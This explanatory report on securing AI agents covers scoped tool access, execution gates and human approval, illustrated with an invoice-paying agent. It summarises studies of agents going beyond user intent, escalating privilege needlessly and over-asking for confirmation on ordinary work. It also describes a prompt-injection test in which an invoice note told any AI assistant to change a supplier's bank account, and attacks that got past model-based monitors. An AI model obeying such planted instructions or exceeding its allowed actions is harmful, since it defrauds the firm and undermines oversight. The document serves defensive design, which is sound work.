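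If a firm gives an agent a shell, it has to limit the environment the shell runs in instead of the tool itself. OpenAI warns that a shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. If the shell runs in a sandbox that contains a copy of one folder and has no network connection or credentials, it can damage little beyond that copy.

The systems the agent works on can also enforce limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent can inspect private code, run tests and propose a change, but the code repository does not let it put that change into use. A manipulated agent could waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm would not reach customers unless someone else accepted the proposal.

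Alhindi used a script in place of the model to simulate an attacker who controls all the agent's code, which is in some ways worse than an agent with a shell. The kernel's limits still blocked 181 of the 248 attacks that succeeded without them, or 73%. The other 67 used only functions that the task needed. The results suggest that limits outside the agent remain useful even when everything inside it is hostile. They also support giving an agent a few narrow functions instead of a shell when those are enough, and the invoice agent needs only six.

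### A task whose needs nobody knows at the start

The invoice agent does the same job 200 times a day, so the firm can write its scope once. A general office assistant may summarise sales in the morning and correct a customer's record in the afternoon. If its scope covers everything staff might ask for, an attacker can use much more access than any one task needs.

One solution is to predict which permissions each task needs. Noyan tested this with 600 requests written for a fictional company with six departments, each request labelled with which of 15 permissions it required. A fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the agent's access, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that read each request and predicted the permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%.

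However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the test requests, and the 84.4% includes permissions it removed by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld necessary permissions from only 11% of requests but granted more unnecessary access. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system ready for use should withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of requests and have a precision of at least 0.90. None of the settings met that standard. An attacker who influences the wording of a request can also make the predictor grant too much access.

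*PRISM* (2026) learns what a task needs by removing tools and checking whether the agent still succeeds. It reduced the blast radius to 15.9% of its level with full access, while agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Before adopting such a system, a firm would want to know how many of the failures came from missing tools.

The alternative is to start with a narrow scope and widen it when necessary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes giving agents high-risk tools only on demand. OpenAI advises that when a legitimate task needs more access than its scope allows, the agent should pause until an extension is approved or denied, either under a policy or by a person. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that agents should also consider privilege while planning, so that they can choose a plan that needs less of it.

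An agent's request for more access is weak evidence that the agent needs it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35 more. The low-privilege tools had failed only because of temporary problems such as connection errors, so retrying them would have been enough. A fixed rule or a person should therefore decide whether to grant more access, and that access should expire when the task ends.

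### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for dangerous combinations of abilities. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter records, for example) or communicate externally.

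An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Meta would require human approval or another reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the firm's orders and makes payments. The firm could remove the third by having a person release each payment, or the first by keeping suppliers' text away from any agent that can pay.

Meta's rule builds on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), in which the programmer Simon Willison warned that combining private data, untrusted content and external communication lets an attacker steal data. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers agents that change things.

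Willison then objected on Hacker News that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input plus the power to change state as "safe", although the pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and updates a company's website could be tricked into publishing an attacker's message. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta's second property partly answers the objection because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. A bank account would presumably count as a sensitive system, and a company's website might too, but the rule then depends on what a firm considers sensitive.

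A more serious problem is that developers usually apply the rule to one agent at a time. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's invoices. One read email, one checked invoices against orders, one approved payments, one sent them and one coordinated the others. Each agent had at most two of the three properties, but the agents passed text to each other, so an instruction in an email could reach an agent that saw private data and could act.

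To test this, Alhindi sent the team an invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note never reached an agent. The result comes from one team, one model and one malicious email, but no instruction can manipulate a model that never receives it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies the same kind of problem across an organisation, where agents in different departments may hold permissions that are dangerous together.

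A simple program works for invoices because the team needs only a few fields, but some text needs a model to interpret it. *L3M* (2026) describes a "quarantined reader", a temporary sub-agent with no access to files or the network. It reads a bug report and answers a single question, and a program converts the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" before passing it on. An attacker who manipulates the sub-agent can cause a wrong answer but cannot send the main agent an instruction. The invoice firm could use the same method to check whether an email disputes an earlier payment.

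A firm can also change an agent's scope during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes software whose rules can refer to earlier actions in a session, so a rule could block outgoing email once an agent has read a confidential contract.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that it does not cover agents' own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted invoices would comply with the rule and could still pay $14,500 on a $1,450 invoice.

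### Should scoping be mandatory everywhere?

There is a strong case for requiring every agent to have scoped tool access. Scoping limits the harm from mistakes, manipulation and faulty tools, and the alternatives that rely on the model have a poor record. Willison reports on a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. By adapting their attacks, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A basic scope also takes little work for an agent with a fixed job. The firm could write the table above in an afternoon, although building the functions that enforce it would take longer.

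The main objection to scoped access is that it can block legitimate work. OpenAI warns that controls which make such work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. If an assistant refused a fifth of reasonable requests, some staff would probably paste the firm's data into a personal account, where the firm would have no controls.

A requirement to scope an agent's tool access can be too easy to meet, because a list that includes every tool is technically a scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the field has no agreed criteria for judging scopes. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented.

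Some work needs broad access. AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. A requirement could make organisations justify broad access, as AISI now does, instead of banning it.

The objection about blocked work applies mainly to systems that predict each task's needs, and Noyan's results are a good reason not to require those systems yet. The objection is much weaker against a fixed list enforced outside the model, combined with expiring credentials and limits on payments and other irreversible actions. Requiring these controls for every agent seems reasonable. For an agent with one job, the fixed list provides most of the benefit of predicting each task's needs, because the role and the task require nearly the same access.

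A general assistant would benefit less from scoped access. In Noyan's test, limiting access by department left more than 70% of the risk-weighted access in place. A firm that cannot write a narrower list for its assistant could divide the work among several agents with fixed jobs, provided it also checks what they can do together.

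## Execution gates

Scoped access sets in advance what an agent can reach, but a permitted tool can still do harm, as the payment function did in Alhindi's tests. Firms therefore also need an execution gate, which checks each action the agent proposes before any software carries it out, and then allows, denies or holds it.

### The reference monitor

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) bases its execution gates on the reference monitor, an idea from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor sits between an untrusted program and the resources the program tries to use. It checks every action, the program cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

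The invoice firm's gate needs all three properties. Every payment must pass through it before reaching the bank, the agent must not be able to edit the file that sets the $2,000 limit, and people must be able to verify how the gate behaves. A short program that compares an amount with a limit is easy to check, but a large language model can't be verified this way because nobody can read through its parameters and confirm how it will treat every invoice.

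### One payment, step by step

Bhattarai and Vu divide the work into three phases. For an invented invoice of $1,450, they would go like this:

1. Propose. The model returns a structured request to pay invoice 4471 against order 882. It picks the action from a fixed list and never writes the message to the bank.
2. Decide. The gate looks up the order, the supplier and the week's earlier payments in the firm's own records, and compares the request with its rules.
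3. Execute. If the gate allows the payment, the payment function takes the supplier's account from the register, writes the message to the bank and sends it.

This payment matches an open order and is under the limit, so the gate allows it. Without a matching order, the gate would deny the payment and the runtime would report the refusal to the model. If the order existed but the invoice was for $2,600, the gate would hold the payment until a staff member decided. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system that refuses a held action if nobody answers within a fixed time, so a payment that staff forget about stays unpaid.

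The gate should not rely on the model's statements for anything it can look up. The gate in *NOMOS* uses only the results of real tool calls and what the user has said. The AISVS draft chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, similarly requires at level 2 that a statement by the model such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not override an access check.

The action that runs must also be the one the gate approved. Jing made the executing software confirm this just before it acted. In 31 tests with altered actions or invalid approvals, the share of attempts blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Each approval also worked only once. For example, permission to pay invoice 4471 should not allow the invoice firm to pay it twice.

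### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state the gate's guarantee as a theorem. Let *A* be the finite set of action types the firm has defined, and let σ be the function that applies the rules. For an action *a* with parameters *p* in context *c*, which includes the requester's identity, σ(*a*, *p*, *c*) is either "allow" or "deny".

The theorem has four conditions. The function σ is correctly implemented, it always gives the same answer to the same inputs, it contains no language model, and every action passes through it. Then, whatever the model outputs:

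if *a* runs with parameters *p* in context *c*, then *a* ∈ *A* and σ(*a*, *p*, *c*) = allow

No text can make the gate run a forbidden action. A hold can be treated as a "deny" that changes to "allow" once the context includes a person's approval.

The result follows almost directly from the conditions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what a firm has to check. Two of the conditions, correct implementation and complete coverage, are hard to meet in practice.

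The theorem also does not show that an authorised action is safe. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation from overall safety, giving the example of a user who is allowed to send email and sends something harmful. An attacker who controls the model cannot change σ but can still choose any action and parameters that σ allows, so the protection depends on how well the rules exclude harmful actions.

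One objection is that a finite list of actions is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that a firm can add any legitimate action to the list. This is convincing for the invoice agent, which needs six functions, but less so for a coding agent that needs a shell.

### Telling the model to ask first

Jing tested whether instructing a model to get approval before it does anything dangerous could replace a gate. The test was part of a study of separation of duties, the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received the same instruction, and each judged 150 cases five times, deciding whether to execute, ask for approval or refuse. The cases included ordinary file operations, plainly dangerous ones such as deleting protected files,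 and disguised dangerous commands.

Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. But Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3% of all its decisions and asked for approval in the rest, never refusing, so it would have scored 100% on dangerous operations. Fewer operations would have run if a person had answered the requests.

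The models also made the opposite error, asking for confirmation on ordinary, legitimate work. Claude Opus 5 did this in 28% of calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%. None of the three models was consistent either. Jing set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, but the five answers to a case still agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An invoice agent that relied on such an instruction might pay one invoice and query an identical one.

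Jing's way of counting shows why the instruction is not a gate. A request for approval protects the firm only if other software stops the action until the answer arrives.

Instructions may still make dangerous proposals rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules. With a neutral rules file and no gate, the agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. With a gate, no agent crossed a boundary, and the gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent repeated a forbidden request seven times, and the gate refused it each time. The numbers are small and the study's formal comparisons were inconclusive, but the results are consistent with the model avoiding most bad actions and the gate stopping the rest.

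### What a gate costs in useful work

Jing's architecture separates four roles: a planner proposes actions, a gate judges them, an executor runs them and an auditor reviews the records. Jing tested it on 313 cases, including 117 disguised attacks that could actually run. With no controls, 98.3% of these attacks succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%.

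The sandbox therefore provided much of the protection. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox, but Jing also ran some of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result there, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close, but the simulation was wrong about which attacks would succeed.

The complete system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The sandbox, not the gate, refused all six. It allowed work in fewer folders than the gate did, so a firm could probably avoid many such refusals by matching the two sets of limits.

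Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions. At Jing's rate of 11.1%, the invoice agent's gate would block more than 5,500 valid payments a year. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, sorting them out would cost about $28,000 a year in staff time. The rate for six narrow functions should be lower than for general computer work, but the firm would have to measure it.

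At 1,635 lines and 17 rules, the code was also short enough to verify in principle, but it still contained four defects. Jing found all four by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One defect made the system refuse actions it should have considered, so it looked stricter when part of it was broken. When Jing deliberately broke part of the system, for example by removing the policy file, it refused to act in 87.5% of cases, but a payment gate should refuse in all of them.

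In some settings, a gate makes an agent more useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of a cheap agent's failures left a wrong result in the database with no error message. Adding checks before each change raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they call this result suggestive because they have not repeated it.

The tests in *NOMOS* are larger. In a simulated airline's customer service, a gate reduced the share of an agent's booking changes that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, but it completed more tasks, since a forbidden cancellation already counted as a failure. In a simulated shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with no significant change in completed tasks.

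The same kind of gate did worse when legitimate work looked like an attack. In a banking test, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%, and in another setting the drop reached 76 percentage points. The failures occurred when an agent had to act on a name or account it had found in something it read. For example, the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The invoice firm would avoid this problem by taking account numbers from its supplier register.

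### How many actions gates check

The theorem assumes that every action passes through the gate. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how far real products meet this condition. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect, and worked out which of them a check could cover from each position in the system. Four of the positions were:

| Position of the check | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the check can read |
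|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of networked tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The full request |
| The agent product's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, parameters and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five of the paths go unchecked at every position outside the kernel, so adding a second gateway would not cover them. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the positions that cover fewer paths.

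A check in the kernel has wide coverage but limited detail. For example, it can detect that a program opened a connection to the bank, but not which invoice the payment was for.

Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 actions through real systems, using a separate kernel sensor to record what happened. A permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. A kernel-level product checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. They did not test the two together, but the separate results suggest that the combination would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

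These runs covered only four of the 15 paths, and the figures for the rest come from analysis of the designs. A checked action may still be unsafe, since the policy may be wrong.

The invoice firm should enforce the gate at the payment function itself. If only that function holds the bank credentials, and it always checks the gate before paying, an action elsewhere on the computer cannot make a payment. Limiting the agent's tools also helps, because an agent with no shell or browser has fewer ways to act that need a gate.

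### Fixed rules or a second model

A gate can apply fixed rules or use a second language model to judge each action. The Command Gate theorem does not cover model-based gates, but they may detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) compared rules with model judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. A set of 174 rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and two of the model judges missed 10.5% each. Error rates alone give little reason to prefer one approach over the other.

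The errors fell in different places, however. One of those judges and the rules together missed only 1.3% of the dangerous actions, close to what one would expect if their errors were unrelated. The two judges together missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many as unrelated errors would produce. A firm that already has one model judge should therefore expect more from adding rules than from adding another model. (No attacker was adapting to the gates in this test, so the rates are not estimates of safety under attack.)

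The rules did badly outside the area they were written for, missing 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a test set involving cloud services. Each model judge caught at least 43 of those 46, counting referrals to a person as catches. *ToolGuardian* (2026) argues more generally that working rules do not prove that the policy is complete.

A model judge can also behave differently after its provider changes the model. In Yang's test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. In part of the test, the provider also supplied a version of another model that Yang had not requested. A firm that uses a model as a gate should use a fixed version where it can, record which version answered, and repeat its tests after every change.

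The most detailed figures from a product in use come from Claude Code, where a model can approve actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow harmless actions such as reading files. A quick model check then examines the rest, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first would block. The model doing the checking receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so that these can't influence its decision.

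Across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, a tradeoff that may suit programmers better than accountants.

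Later results were better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the system blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 sessions. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system, it missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic has added categories of action that the judge should never approve, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

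Rules are much faster than model-based checks. In tests with simulated robots, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured almost no delay per task for pure rules, under a second for checks by a single specialised model, and 7.59 to 22.81 seconds for designs that used larger models for several steps. *Jev-Guard* (2026) found a smaller gap, with review taking 1.33 seconds per task for a gate built on a tree of policies and 4.80 seconds for a model judge. Neither let through a violation of the policies tested. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the policy-tree gate and 57 with the model judge, a difference that could be due to chance.

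Price matters more to the invoice firm than speed. Even 22.81 seconds on each of 200 invoices would add only about 76 minutes of computer time a day. Jing's three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, which would come to $11,000 a year for 50,000 invoices. That is more than the $10,000 in yearly losses that remained with the payment cap in the earlier example. But the cheapest model cost about 1/400 as much as the most expensive, so the firm might find one worth paying for.

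### A permitted action that nobody intended

In the banking tests for *NOMOS*, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permitted them, so the user lost money even though the attacker gained nothing.

The invoice agent could make a similar mistake without any attacker. Suppose the warehouse has returned a faulty delivery but nobody has closed the purchase order. The supplier's invoice still matches an open order, the amount is right and the account is genuine, so the gate allows a payment the firm doesn't want to make.

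The firm can add a rule allowing payment only for deliveries the warehouse has accepted. This is ordinary accounting practice and would probably prevent most unwanted payments of this kind, but the next one may be unwanted because of a fact that isn't in any record.

A second model could look more broadly for signs that the user intended an action, but Anthropic's system made many of its mistakes when judging intent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judging model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not agreed to an irreversible deletion.

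Giving the judge more context might help, but it also creates a risk. The supplier's emails might mention the returned delivery, but they come from an outsider who wants to be paid. Anthropic withholds such material from its judge for this reason and accepts that the judge will have less information.

Software can also check an action after it runs. At level 2, the AISVS draft calls for software to confirm that the action had its intended result and no unintended effects, and to contain the damage otherwise. This may be too late to recover the money from a bank transfer, but it could stop a second payment of the same kind.

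### A harmful sequence of harmless steps

A gate that judges each action alone can approve a long series of actions that no one would approve as a whole. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) shows this with 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable by itself. A gate without memory approved all 500. A gate that used the same scoring but also kept a record of earlier requests let 2 run, began referring requests to a person after 3 and refused them after 11.

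The second gate also used fixed rules rather than a language model. It needed a history of earlier requests and usually reached a decision in less than a millionth of a second. In practice, the slow part is fetching that history from a database.

The test results are weaker evidence than they appear. Fernandez designed the sequence to be harmful only as a whole, so a gate without memory could not catch it. The same thresholds might stop the invoice agent's normal work after its second payment of the day. A useful gate has to distinguish 200 payments to different suppliers from 50 to the same one.

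In an earlier version of Fernandez's gate, frequent harmless activity in one area raised an agent's risk score everywhere, so the gate refused legitimate requests in unrelated areas. Fernandez fixed this by counting each kind of action on each resource separately. The invoice firm's limit of $6,000 per supplier per week works similarly. After three $2,000 payments to one supplier in a week, the gate would stop a fourth but still allow payments to other suppliers.

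Checking simple totals does not catch every bad sequence of actions. A fixed rule can block outgoing email after an agent reads a confidential contract, but someone must anticipate each such combination.

### Which gates to require

There is a strong case for requiring a basic gate on any agent that can move money, delete data or contact outsiders. A gate can enforce limits regardless of what the model has read, it takes almost no time to decide, and a tester can check it by submitting an action that it should refuse. In Toyoda and colleagues' measurements, the software begins a run only after the control has refused a forbidden action. A firm could run the same test each time it starts its agent.

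There is less evidence about attackers who adapt to a gate of this kind. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test. The gate held, but the testers used a single attack template. This limited evidence is a good reason to keep the mandatory rules few and simple.

The requirement for the invoice firm should be more specific than "have a gate". It should specify that every payment passes through a check outside the model, that the check uses the firm's own records, that the agent cannot edit the rules, and that no payment runs if the check is unavailable.

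Gates that consider more context belong at higher levels, though not all at the same one. The AISVS draft puts fresh authorisation of every call in its current context at level 2, one level above its fixed checks. For payments, a running total per supplier seems simple and useful enough to include in the basic gate. Checks on the results of actions and rules about combinations of actions take more work to design and are better as recommendations.

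A second model is harder to rank because its value depends on the agent. For a coding assistant with thousands of possible commands, it may catch dangers that no list of rules would cover, and it is much better than letting every command run. For the invoice agent, whose few actions are easy to describe in advance, it would add cost and a new source of errors. In either case, a firm should use it to block or hold actions that the fixed rules would allow, and never to allow an action they forbid.

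## Human approval

Human approval is a person's decision on whether the runtime should carry out a specific action that an execution gate has held. The person can draw on facts that no rule covers. For example, a clerk who remembers that the warehouse sent back a faulty delivery can refuse a payment that every fixed rule would allow. But the clerk can also click "approve" out of habit, and in recent experiments people approved many requests they should have refused.

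### Four kinds of human oversight

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe four different arrangements, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends all of them:

- In approval, nothing happens until a person agrees.
- In live supervision, a person watches the agent and can interrupt it. The action goes ahead unless the person steps in.
- In review afterwards, a person checks what the agent did and reverses whatever is still reversible.
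- In escalation, the agent stops and asks for help because it is unsure.

These forms of oversight differ greatly when the agent is making a payment. A supervisor would probably notice a bad transfer too late to stop it. A review the next morning could stop a second payment to the same thief but might not recover the first. Escalation depends on the agent recognizing that it is unsure, so it would not catch a payment where the agent confidently misread $1,450 as $14,500.

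Escalation is still useful on difficult work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises a study of Claude Code in use. On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same study that new users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often. They seem to have moved from approval to live supervision, which may suit programmers, who can often undo an edit, but doesn't suit an agent that sends money.

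*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most current products ask for approval of each command or call, while some ask for approval of a batch of related actions or a whole plan. Some products also let the person edit the action. A clerk who spotted the misread invoice could then correct the amount, and the gate would check the payment again.

### Who decides when to ask

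According to the Five Eyes guidance, a system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. A manipulated agent may treat a theft as routine, and in Jing's tests even ordinary models gave inconsistent answers about when to ask for approval. The agent can reasonably ask more often than the rules require, but it must not be able to ask less often.

The agencies also want stronger safeguards where the stakes are higher. Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood of going wrong and its reversibility, and require approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset, the deletion of critical records or a connection out of the network. They should quarantine requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them, presumably because an attacker would want to remove the evidence. They should also decide in advance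 who is responsible when the system causes harm.

For the invoice agent, the classification might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the firm undo it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Small | Nothing to undo | Log it |
| Reply to a supplier | A leak of one supplier's data | No | Fixed address, with a sample reviewed later |
| Pay up to $2,000 | $2,000 | Rarely | Execution gate, with a sample reviewed later |
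| Pay more than $2,000 | The full amount | Rarely | Execution gate, then human approval |
| Delete a payment record | A hidden theft | Perhaps from a backup | No such tool for the agent |

### What makes an approval valid

The AISVS draft chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* requires human approval of financial transfers at level 1 and adds four requirements for approvals at level 2. The approver must see the complete action, and the approval must apply only to that action's exact parameters, work only once, and expire within a set time.

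If the screen hides part of the action, the person approves something they haven't seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. One prompt asked permission to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. The equivalent on the invoice firm's screen would be a supplier's name and an invoice number with no amount.

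If the approval is not tied to the parameters, the agent can get approval for one payment and make a different one. Suppose a clerk approves $2,600 and the runtime records only that the clerk approved a payment to this supplier. The agent could then submit $26,000. To prevent this, the runtime can compute a cryptographic signature from the supplier, amount, invoice number and requester. If any of these changes, the signature no longer matches and the payment function does not run.

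Reusable approvals can cause double payments even without an attacker. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the runtime might retry and pay the supplier twice. Giving every approval a unique number lets the payment function reject the second attempt.

An approval with no expiry can still take effect after the facts that justified it have changed. A clerk might approve a payment on Monday, just before the bank connection fails. The warehouse returns the goods on Wednesday, and on Thursday the connection recovers and the payment goes out. If the approval had expired after an hour, the clerk would have had to review the payment again.

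Human approval depends on the agent being unable to approve its own requests. An agent that can read a manager's mailbox might be able to follow the approval link sent there. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, has approvers sign each exact action with a key they hold themselves, after the signing device verifies their identity. A firm could get much of the same protection by putting approvals in a separate system that the agent cannot access.

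### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval can meet every requirement above and still be a mistake, because the danger may lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

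They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
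| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The final screen showed, in plain words, that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. It linked to the supporting log entries, and the reviewer had to judge whether the user's restriction allowed the agent to send it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it added 8.3 percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, this gain was not statistically significant. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, the rearranged screen did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

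The consequence statement comes from software that tracks where each file's contents originated. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in a separate test the software detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusted it would probably miss many of the rest, so reviewers also need the links to the evidence.

For a large payment, the invoice firm's screen should show the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the supplier's recent payments, all taken from the firm's own records. The agent's explanation is less useful, since a manipulated agent may repeat the attacker's story.

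### Two hundred requests a day, or ten

If a clerk at the invoice firm spends 20 seconds approving each of the 200 daily payments, the work takes about 67 minutes a day and costs about $16,700 a year at $60 an hour. If five payments a year are manipulated, the clerk sees one about every 50 working days, among 10,000 requests. In 20 seconds, the clerk can compare two numbers on a screen but can't phone a supplier.

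Now suppose the clerk reviews only payments above $2,000, and there are 10 of these a day (half as many as in the earlier example), or 2,500 a year. At three minutes each, the reviews take 30 minutes a day and cost $7,500 a year. If all five attacks request more than $2,000, 1 request in 500 is bad, which is 20 times the earlier rate. The clerk also has nine times as long to examine each request.

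Attackers who stay below the cap avoid the clerk altogether, so the firm still needs its weekly limit per supplier.

A more serious weakness is that approval can let through payments that the cap would have blocked. The earlier calculation assumed that staff would reject every forged invoice above $2,000. If they caught only half of five $100,000 thefts, the firm would lose $250,000 a year. Staff would have to catch 98% to reduce the loss to the $10,000 expected with the cap alone.

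The firm can reduce this dependence with a second limit, such as letting a clerk approve payments of up to $20,000 and having the finance director make anything larger directly through the bank. If five thefts were attempted at the new limit and half were caught, the firm would lose $50,000. This is still five times the loss under a cap with no exceptions, so the firm should compare it with the cost of having staff make all payments above that cap themselves.

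### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users approve without checking. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often.

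An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's model-based check, described earlier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Adding the testers' hurried reviews would have blocked only six more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

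Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, because it published the study while making the model-based check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. An accounts clerk who answers for the firm's money might take more care. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 email, travel and purchasing actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and took about eight seconds per decision. Those who reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them blocked 53.9%.

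Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but many would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. Even so, an "ask" rule helps only if the person later makes the right decision. If a firm already knows it would refuse an action, it should set the rule to "never".

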